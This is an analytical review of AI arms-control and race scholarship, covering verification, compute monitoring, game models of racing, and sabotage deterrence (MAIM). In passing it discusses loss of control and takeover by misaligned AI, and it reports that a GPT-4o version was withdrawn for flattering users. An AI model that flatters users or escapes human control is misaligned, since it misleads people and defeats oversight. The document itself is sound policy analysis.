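States can make a deal without inspectors if satellites and spies already detect cheating well enough. Otherwise, they need inspections that reveal cheating but little else. Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in several negotiations. The table adds the Biological Weapons Convention to their cases.

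| Weapons | Could rivals check from outside? | What inspectors might also learn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes | No inspectors needed | Naval treaties |
| Armies and aircraft, same period | No | How little Britain had in its stores | No treaty |
| ABM sites and missile silos, 1972 | Yes | No inspectors needed | ABM Treaty and SALT I |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | No | Little, after a redesign | Treaty with inspections |
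| Iraq's suspected weapons, 1991-2003 | No | How to find and overthrow Saddam Hussein | No lasting deal, then war |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No | Defence research and company secrets | Ban without verification |

Iraq is the most striking case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Almost all the confrontations concerned Saddam's palaces and the security office that protected him. He had reason to fear the inspections, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. This seems too strong, because some American officials wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons.

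The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. Satellites could not reliably track these missiles because they travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty limited monitoring of production to one factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Both sides knew that some cheating might go unnoticed but thought the chance of detection was high enough.

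Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues instead that there are few agreements because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it, which leaves nothing meaningful they can agree on. Coe and Vaynman reply to such arguments that hostile aims do not matter if cheating would be caught quickly. The naval treaties support both sides. Japan accepted limits for more than a decade but abandoned them in the 1930s, once its government wanted expansion more than restraint.

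The Biological Weapons Convention fits the theory less neatly, since states signed a ban they could not verify. The United States had already given up its biological weapons and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence, so it had little to lose from signing. The Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale, as the theory would predict, since it had little chance of being caught.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed any cheating but nothing else, a deal would always be possible, even over a weapon that could quickly become decisive. But this result assumes that arming takes many small steps, so that the other side can respond after seeing the first few. An intelligence explosion might not leave enough time for that.

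### AI in the dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, and that because AI is spreading through the whole economy and most weapons systems, an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference would also learn many other secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe raise this objection to an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about the host country's army. Checking what an AI model is for could require access to its algorithms, its training data and information about how companies and armed forces use it. Vaynman and Volpe expect the problem to spread to weapons that are now easy to recognise. An uncrewed warship, for example, would not need living quarters, so it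 might look just like a robotic cargo ship.

They think governments could still choose to keep military systems recognisable. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. They later put the missiles in hardened silos and left the space rockets on open launch pads, so satellites could easily tell them apart. The proposed cartel of states and companies could create similar differences on purpose. Besides using distinct hardware, members might run military AI on separate networks, attach cryptographic watermarks to it or require it to explain its decisions in terms auditors could follow. Members would sell advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules.

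Companies might join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and could refuse to buy from companies that don't join. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments could also enforce rules in ways that companies cannot, as customs agencies do in the Kimberley Process against the trade in conflict diamonds.

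The comparison with missile silos has a weakness. Armed forces built silos to protect their missiles, and satellites could recognise the silos as a side effect. A military has some reason to isolate its AI from public networks, but much less reason to label it. A watermark would identify only the systems that a government wanted others to recognise, because a cheating government could leave it off.

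Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would work only if no member could keep a large advantage secret for long and if the first to reach AGI could not eliminate its rivals. Fear of such an advantage is what makes the AI race dangerous. Recognisable military systems would also do little about a civilian AI system that escaped control.

### Counting chips instead of judging purposes

Researchers who study AI verification avoid part of this problem by looking at what developers need to build advanced AI. If an agreement limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, it does not matter whether the model is military or civilian. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that satellites can easily spot. The ABM negotiators made a similar choice when they limited radars and launchers, although missile-defence radars,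 unlike AI chips, had few civilian uses.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how checks on training could work. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of how it had trained the model. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, then rerun parts of the training in a secure facility to check the developer's records. They would also track sales of new chips so that nobody could stockpile them in secret.

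In a 2025 study, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI by several independent methods at once, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually do this, but many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them.

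The table gives a rough assessment of what two rival governments could check.

| Claim | How to check it | Could it work now? | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All very large data centres are declared | Satellites, electricity use, chip sales | Largely, but not for small or scattered sites | Few |
| A site holds only the declared chips | Inspectors count them | Yes, if the host allows it | Layout and capacity of the site |
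| A training run stayed within agreed limits | Chip records and partial reruns | Not yet between rivals | Training data, methods and the model |
| A known model lacks a dangerous ability | Outside testing | Partly, because tests can miss abilities | Access to the model |
| No secret model exists | All of these, with wide access and informants | No | Much of the country's computing |

The first two checks come closest to the SALT bargain, but a list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. The Soviet Union objected to inspections of uranium mines in 1946 for the same reason. The third check would need a device similar to the INF sensor, one that shows only whether a developer followed the rules. Both sides would have to trust the device, although each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

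All these checks also get harder if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips, because governments would then have to lower the limits and inspect more sites, including many that do ordinary commercial work. A body like the Standing Consultative Commission could revise the limits and deal with suspicious findings. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 might be a first step towards one.

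Vaynman and Volpe are therefore probably right about a ban on military AI, which, like the Biological Weapons Convention, would separate allowed from prohibited work by its purpose. Their argument is weaker against limits on very large training runs.

### Proving restraint

A government might also try to reassure its rivals without limiting how capable its AI becomes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, so that rivals have less reason to start a preventive war.

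According to one analysis, a promise not to crush a rival is weak if the prize for breaking it is large enough. Suppose that crushing a rival would be worth 10 to an aggressive American government and that the penalty for breaking its promise would be 3. The government would gain 7 by breaking the promise, so the promise is convincing only if the penalty is at least 10. Spending money in advance to show good faith does not help, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its promise. Rivals would also have to trust future leaders, whose aims might change once they had overwhelming power.

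It would be more reassuring if American AI systems could not help with such an attack, or would refuse to. The main obstacle is verification, because rivals would have to confirm both that the known systems would not help and that there were no secret ones. Patell and Guest think that the technology for checking known systems is immature, and that ruling out secret ones might require tracking computing power across much of the United States. Even a successful test could soon be out of date, since anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply train it to stop refusing. Chips designed to enforce limits on what AI systems can do might take several years to develop.

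One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas needs less inspection. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This would work only if losing the chips mattered to a United States that AI had made far richer, and if the host could act before American forces took them back. Patell and Guest consider such an arrangement very unlikely today.

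They are more hopeful if rivals are unsure whether AI can bring decisive power, or whether the United States would abuse it. Modest evidence of restraint might then be enough to prevent a war. Some of that evidence, such as a law requiring Congress to approve a first strike, would be public and would expose no technical secrets. Such a law would need careful wording, though. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week, and an attack by AI-enabled weapons might meet neither condition.

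## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, urged Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, not a secret government laboratory. It also wanted the government to give AI projects priority for scarce supplies.

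The original Manhattan Project also began as a race. Scientists in Britain and the United States feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They learned only late in the war that the German programme was far behind, and the American work continued anyway. Whether China is really racing for AGI therefore matters a good deal.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to bring a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and feared that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. He argued that a healthy American lead would prevent this. It would also help with safety, because the United States could use part of that lead to work on alignment, which means making AI systems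 pursue the goals their designers intend. The United States could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an argument of this kind must assume that AGI is feasible soon and would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage. It must also assume that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or is likely to start. Supporters often add that AGI would speed up economic growth and medical research, so delay would postpone these benefits. They also argue that slowing AI down would slow alignment research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and may eventually need them as assistants.

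The point about alignment research is good, but it supports having both advanced systems and time to study them. A race produces the systems but uses up the time needed to study them. Aschenbrenner answers that a large enough lead would provide both the systems and the time.

Rendall and colleagues doubt the rest of his plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting the safety regime or disarm it without intolerable harm. It would also have to want a safety regime once it had won. An American monopoly on superintelligence might also help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

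### What Washington did

A month after the Commission's report, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea had so far had little influence on American military or industrial policy. Most politicians wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

The language changed under President Trump. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and said the United States and its allies must win. The administration promised to remove regulatory barriers and spoke of "global AI dominance". The head of the government's AI safety institute had left in February 2025, and Rendall and colleagues report that the administration's early attempt to dismiss all probationary staff covered most federal employees who worked on AI. In September 2026 Trump was still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI,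 WINS!"

But the government has not set up a project to build AGI. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that his executive order compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI in scientific research. Private companies still develop the leading American models, and since 2024 the government has loosened restrictions on them without taking control of their work. It has also repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently tried to race.

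### Is China racing?

China's government talks more about using AI than about AGI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for the penetration of AI agents and AI-equipped devices in the economy to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

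Some Chinese companies do have this ambition. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Wu's plans as a reason for the United States not to stop unilaterally.

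The goals of two companies are weak evidence of a national race, because the government's strategy may differ. The evidence against a race is also limited, because it comes mostly from what China says and does in public. A government racing in secret would have to hide a great deal of computing power, which is hard but perhaps not impossible. On current evidence, China seems to put AI adoption first.

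This does not fully answer the case for racing, which requires only that a rival is likely to start. Many of the chips and engineers that bring AI to factories and offices could also help build AGI, so China could change course fairly quickly.

### When caution pays

Supporters of a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with a game in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. Many critics think a race is closer to a stag hunt. The following game, with invented numbers, shows that either description can be right, depending on how likely a race is to end in a loss of control.

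Suppose that mutual caution is worth 6 to each state, winning a race is worth 10, losing it is worth −5 and a loss of control is worth −50 to both. A state that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. There is no risk of losing control if both states are cautious, and a risk p if one or both race.

If there is no risk of losing control, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival is cautious, racing yields 10 and caution yields 6. If the rival races, racing yields an even chance of 10 or −5, an average of 2.5, while caution yields a certain −5.

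With a risk of p, racing against a cautious rival is worth 10(1 − p) − 50p, or 10 − 60p. This falls below 6 when p is more than 4/60, about 6.7%. Above that level, caution is the best reply to caution, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

| What the two states do | Value to this state | No risk | 5% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| This state races alone | 10 − 60p | 10 | 7 | 4 |
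| Both race | 2.5 − 52.5p | 2.5 | −0.1 | −2.75 |
| This state is cautious, its rival races | −5 − 45p | −5 | −7.25 | −9.5 |

Even at a risk of 10%, a state that expects its rival to race should race too, because racing is then worth −2.75 and holding back is worth −9.5. Holding back alone does not remove the danger, since the rival can still lose control. The better choice therefore depends on q, the probability the state assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 6q − 9.5(1 − q) and racing is worth 4q − 2.75(1 − q). The two are equal when q is 6.75/8.75, so a state should hold back only if it is at least 77% sure that its rival will. At a risk of 20%, the threshold falls to about 43%.

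This result depends on the assumption that the risk is the same whether one state races or both do. If a state racing alone can take more precautions, so that the risk is 5% rather than the 10% when both race, then racing alone is worth 7, more than the 6 from mutual caution, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. This is close to Aschenbrenner's view of a comfortable lead. He and his critics therefore disagree partly about whether a state can race and be careful at the same time.

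### Safety and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each team chooses how many precautions to give up for speed, and the winner's choice sets the chance of disaster. According to Roussel and colleagues' summary, competition leads teams to skimp on safety, and so does knowing too much about a rival's progress. A team that can see it is level with its rival knows that a small cut in safety could put it ahead, but without that information it has less reason to think any particular cut will decide the race.

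More competitors also make safety harder to sustain. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects had no realistic chance of matching the largest companies, so two-player models are a fair simplification for now. They would be less accurate if AGI required fewer chips.

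### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that the same assumptions meant to justify a race also imply that it would be extremely dangerous.

A rival facing such an advantage would have good reason to attack the leading project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, each with a problem. China might not attack if it failed to grasp what superintelligence means, but it would then have no project for the United States to beat. The United States might hide its progress, but chips, energy use and researchers are hard to conceal. China might also hold off if it thought it could still win, but the race would then be close, leaving the United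 States no spare time for safety.

If AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because a system that could defeat every other army could defeat its owner's too. To get so far ahead of all other systems, it would probably have to improve very fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it would gain the same advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy, which the race is meant to protect, would survive this.

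Their argument does not cover the case in which China has not yet understood the stakes. An American government might want to race because it expects China to understand them later and hopes to finish first. That would be a gamble on China remaining unaware until the project is finished, and a public call for a new Manhattan Project would make that less likely.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a stag hunt, but they show how a frightened state could still choose to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders think Chinese dominance would be as bad as a loss of control, they will accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one. A verification system that reduced the risk of China building one to below 10% would reverse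 the choice.

How much trust the two sides need in a stag hunt depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 and mutual racing 1, and their description implies that racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. The earlier example was also a stag hunt, but it required 77%.

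### Many risks, or one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would raise several risks of catastrophe, which they define as the death of at least 100 million people or something comparably bad. The risks they list are a takeover by misaligned AI, the misuse of AI that obeys its owners, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI as people come to rely on it. These risks depend on different assumptions, so a sceptic who rejects one still has to consider the others.

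If each of the five risks had an independent 3% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one would occur is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. This is more than twice the 6.7% at which caution became the better choice in the illustrative game, and someone who doubts a takeover could accept it without changing their mind. However, only the risk that racing adds should count against racing, and people might slowly hand over power to AI even if no government were in a hurry.

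Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner of a race could dominate the losers. If it could not, there would be less reason to fear losing. They accept that racing might be right against an opponent certain to race, but find such certainty implausible, partly because each side can influence what the other does.

### A model of a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues try to find out how bad a loss of control would have to be for two self-interested states to pause. In their model, a state either races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. They chose 15% with reference to surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They measure the harm of losing control relative to the value of winning safely, so a harm of 2 means losing control would be twice as bad as winning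 safely would be good.

The result depends on how much the winner gains over the loser and how uncertain the race is. For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give these thresholds.

| Setting | Both race if losing control costs less than | Both pause if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
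| Loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. More uncertainty helps because a state that cannot be sure of overtaking its rival gains less by cutting corners. Sharing the benefits also helps, since it makes losing less harmful.

When one state is well ahead, a different problem can arise, in which the leader is careful but the laggard still endangers everyone by racing. Suppose that the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice, that the winner takes everything and that there is little uncertainty. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to about 38% by racing. If the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader prefers to be careful even though it expects the laggard to race.

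The word "moratorium" is misleading here because when two equal states both pause in this model, each still has a 50% chance of winning. The model therefore describes a slow, careful race better than a ban. A real ban might be harder to sustain because neither side could hope to win under it. The two states also choose only once in the model, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, whereas real governments could watch each other and change their minds.

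Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause may be closer than people assume, because fear of losing control has grown. They point to opinion polls, warnings from scientists, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks. But the government actions they list date from 2023 and 2024, and American policy has since moved the other way, so rising public concern has not reliably changed what the government does.

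The critics of racing are also a fairly small group. Leonard Dung wrote or co-wrote three of the papers discussed here, and two employees of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, helped write the moratorium model. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among several independent groups would be, though this does not make their mathematics wrong.

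### Faster or slower

If a race does happen, a slower one may not be safer. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for a faster race on the grounds that it would shorten the uncertain years before AGI.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, since it could simulate a crisis, show leaders how a blockade or sanctions might lead to escalation, and give rivals a common forecast to argue about. She expects governments and companies to build their own systems and agree on methods for testing them, rather than share a single system under the United Nations. She assumes moderate openness, in which rivals can see each other's test results and scale of computing but not code. She admits that a state might gain by hiding its progress while others reveal theirs.

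Her historical example does not support her argument very well. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to uncertainty, but the United States had the atomic bomb throughout those years, and the Soviet Union had it from 1949. The uncertainty lasted beyond the bomb's arrival, until both sides had built forces and habits that made their behaviour more predictable.

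Brundage fears that speed leads to cut corners, and there is some evidence for this from the companies. In 2023 they sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that say they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much, a fault that Brundage thinks companies could have caught before release. None of this proves that governments would behave the same way, but they would probably depend on the same companies.

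He expects haste to make several kinds of crisis more likely. One is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. Others are an attack by a state that fears its rival's progress, terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and a loss of control. To prevent these crises, he wants common standards for safety and security, ways to check compliance, and incentives to take part.

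Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race might remove decades of uncertainty. Brundage expected AI of roughly this kind by the end of 2027, which would leave very little uncertainty to remove or time for safety. If he is even roughly right, her argument for speeding up is much weaker.

Openness makes a government less likely to start a war by misjudging its rival. But in Armstrong et al.'s model, teams take more risks with safety when they know each other's capabilities. An agreement to share information would therefore work best alongside common safety standards, which would keep a state from dropping its precautions if it discovered it was slightly behind.

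### Forty-three practice races

There are no real AGI races to study yet, so some researchers simulate them with human players. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reports observations from 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players.

The players form four or more teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team takes up to two policy actions and chooses which AI research to fund. It can keep its choices secret. Teams build military, cyber and diplomatic power, and the facilitator decides what their actions achieve. If a team deploys very advanced AI, a dice roll determines whether it is safe, with better odds for teams that invested in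 safety.

In the games, races usually developed, and companies that talked to governments about safety often neglected it themselves. Spying and theft were common. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Players seldom agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, someone often cheated. When a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitators almost always gave it the choice to wait because of safety concerns, and no team chose to wait.

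The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on a treaty with strong verification, though even then the ending usually depended on dice rolls. The facilitators came to believe that such a treaty must also guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments, since a state that expects the winner to abolish it has little reason to wait.

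Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence that the losing side would attack, but the games are fairly weak evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote up the results, and they admit that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They filled in the standard report for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper gives few exact counts. Many players came from groups already worried about AI. A game also has to end in a few hours, and the players do not live with the consequences, so they may find waiting duller than a president would.

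The refusal to delay is more informative. Most of these players knew about the risks, and many worked on them or were training to, so ignorance does not explain their choice. They seem to have thought that another team would go ahead if they did not, and cooperation in a stag hunt fails when players expect this of each other.

### Can talk of a race start one?

In the illustrative game with a 10% risk, a government should hold back only if it is at least 77% sure that its rival will too. Chinese leaders who were 80% sure of American restraint would therefore hold back. If a prominent American call for a race reduced their confidence to 75%, racing would become their better choice, even though neither country's aims or technology had changed. American officials could then cite the Chinese response as evidence that they had been right.

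Talk of a race can provoke one only in a stag hunt, and only when states are unsure of each other. Nearly two years after the Commission's recommendation, Rendall and colleagues still do not find that China is obviously racing. Their warning that the American story might provoke China into a race is therefore a reasonable prediction, but no one has observed this yet.

The effect inside the United States is easier to see. Opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, say rules would let competitors catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI used the race with China to argue against limits on its use of copyrighted material. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Like Britain's arms makers in 1909, these companies have a stake in the policy they recommend, and the Commission's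 proposal would have sent public contracts to their industry.

Keeping quiet about a real race would also be dangerous. In the example, a state that wrongly trusts its rival gets a payoff of −9.5, while one that races because it wrongly suspects a cautious rival gets 4 instead of 6. A government therefore has good reason to look hard for signs of a Chinese AGI project. It can do so without announcing a race of its own, and its findings would be more useful than assuming that China must be racing.

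Rendall and colleagues also suggest that the United States share what it learns about alignment, even without an agreement. During the Cold War it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Sharing safety research would make a race less deadly, and might show that the United States did not want one.

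In the illustrative game, however, safer technology can make racing more tempting. If shared research cut the risk from 10% to 5%, a race between both states would be worth about −0.1 to each instead of −2.75. But racing alone would then be worth 7, more than the 6 from mutual caution, so even a state that fully trusted its rival would want to race. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that apparent success with alignment could make governments complacent. Sharing safety research is clearly worthwhile if a race is going to happen anyway. But if two governments are holding back because they fear losing control, they would need another reason to do so before that fear fades.

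## The proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threat of sabotage

A government that trusts its own AI might still hold back if it expected a rival to sabotage the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy based on this expectation, as an alternative to a race for an American monopoly. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers.

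### From spying to strikes on data centres

MAIM starts from the premise that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, since every other state would be threatened if the rival gained a decisive strategic advantage or lost control of the system. Promises would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, remark that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to respond to this commitment problem by disabling the project before it succeeds.

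Under the proposal, a state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. Each step would carry a greater risk of war than the one before, and would give the rival another chance to stop. If both sides foresaw this, neither would make a bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up.

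Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because a destabilising project would be fairly easy to sabotage. Developers could not easily move their huge data centres underground, and Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies remarkably lax. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that companies would rather spend on competing.

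*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome, and cites three precedents: Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states sabotage programmes they fear. They are weaker evidence for deterrence, because the sabotage in each was mostly one-sided, and Iran and North Korea continued their programmes.

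MAIM is therefore partly a forecast that states will threaten each other's projects whatever anyone recommends, and partly advice on making those threats less likely to cause a war. Under this advice, governments would tell each other which activities they would not tolerate and how they might respond. They would put large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also agree on ways to distinguish a destabilising project from an ordinary AI service, eventually with inspections, and would avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that they seemed to be preparing for a breakout.

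The simplest version of the proposal needs no treaty. It is meant only to delay superintelligence for some years, until states could move to a more stable arrangement that they could verify. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that rivals would accept a voluntary halt in the meantime, since neither side could detect and stop cheating by the other.

### Attacking before the danger exists

Under MAIM, states threaten to attack a rival's project before it produces the feared capability, rather than to retaliate after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They reply to critics that MAIM does not have to meet the conditions for nuclear deterrence because it does not depend on retaliation.

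That is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM must copy nuclear deterrence to work at all, but the difference in timing still affects what a frightened government does when it is unsure. Uncertainty favours restraint when a government trusts its second-strike forces, because it can wait for better information and still retaliate later. If it relies on sabotage instead, uncertainty favours action, since waiting may lose it its only chance.

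The timing also matters for law and diplomacy. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually is not, and most attacks under MAIM would be preventive. Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, had already criticised MAIM's threats in March 2025 as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that other states could treat it as an act of war and sabotage it in self-defence. They expect norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. Their argument is strongest against a government that has announced such a bid, and harder to apply to a company that says, perhaps sincerely, that it is building a better product.

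For MAIM to deter a superintelligence project, the rival must know roughly what would provoke an attack, and the threatening state must be able to detect such a provocation. The attack must be likely to set the project back far enough to matter. The rival must believe that the threatening state would carry it out, and also needs some assurance that holding back will keep it safe.

### The red line

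Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line, which they call an intelligence recursion. A state would cross it when a huge number of AI systems were designing the next generation of AI without human help. In today's research, AI only assists people. They think even that state's allies would have reason to worry, because a loss of control over the AI would threaten them too.

David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that such a process might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years, and that states with good monitoring could agree on an earlier line to give themselves more time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise finds that progress over months to years would probably give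 China time to notice and respond, though a sudden breakthrough in algorithms could catch it by surprise.

Other critics say that MAIM's red lines are too vague. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept, however, that a line as vague as "AGI" would not influence anyone. Mueller says that an explicit red line makes a threat more credible but also shows an opponent how far it can safely go.

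Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with the power grid is imperfect, because a blackout is sudden and obvious to everyone, while companies can automate research gradually. If the red line is full autonomy, a company could stay just short of it by keeping a few people in the process. A lower line may cover work that several companies already do. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most leading companies are planning for a recursion. A red line there would forbid something these companies openly intend to do, so someone would probably test it.

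### What a rival can see

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold 2025) gives the fullest account of why a government might fail to notice that its rival had crossed the threshold for sabotage. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks MAIM could work if states could observe each other much better than they can now.

His first concern is that governments would watch chips, computing power and data centres, which are easiest to count, and miss better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data, which could matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

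A breakthrough could also come too fast for spies to report it and leaders to act on it. The work takes place in many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States, and some companies spread it over several sites. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China for now because American companies guard their secrets poorly, whereas leading Chinese companies have close ties to a state with few limits on counterintelligence. However, Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which gives outsiders some view of their progress.

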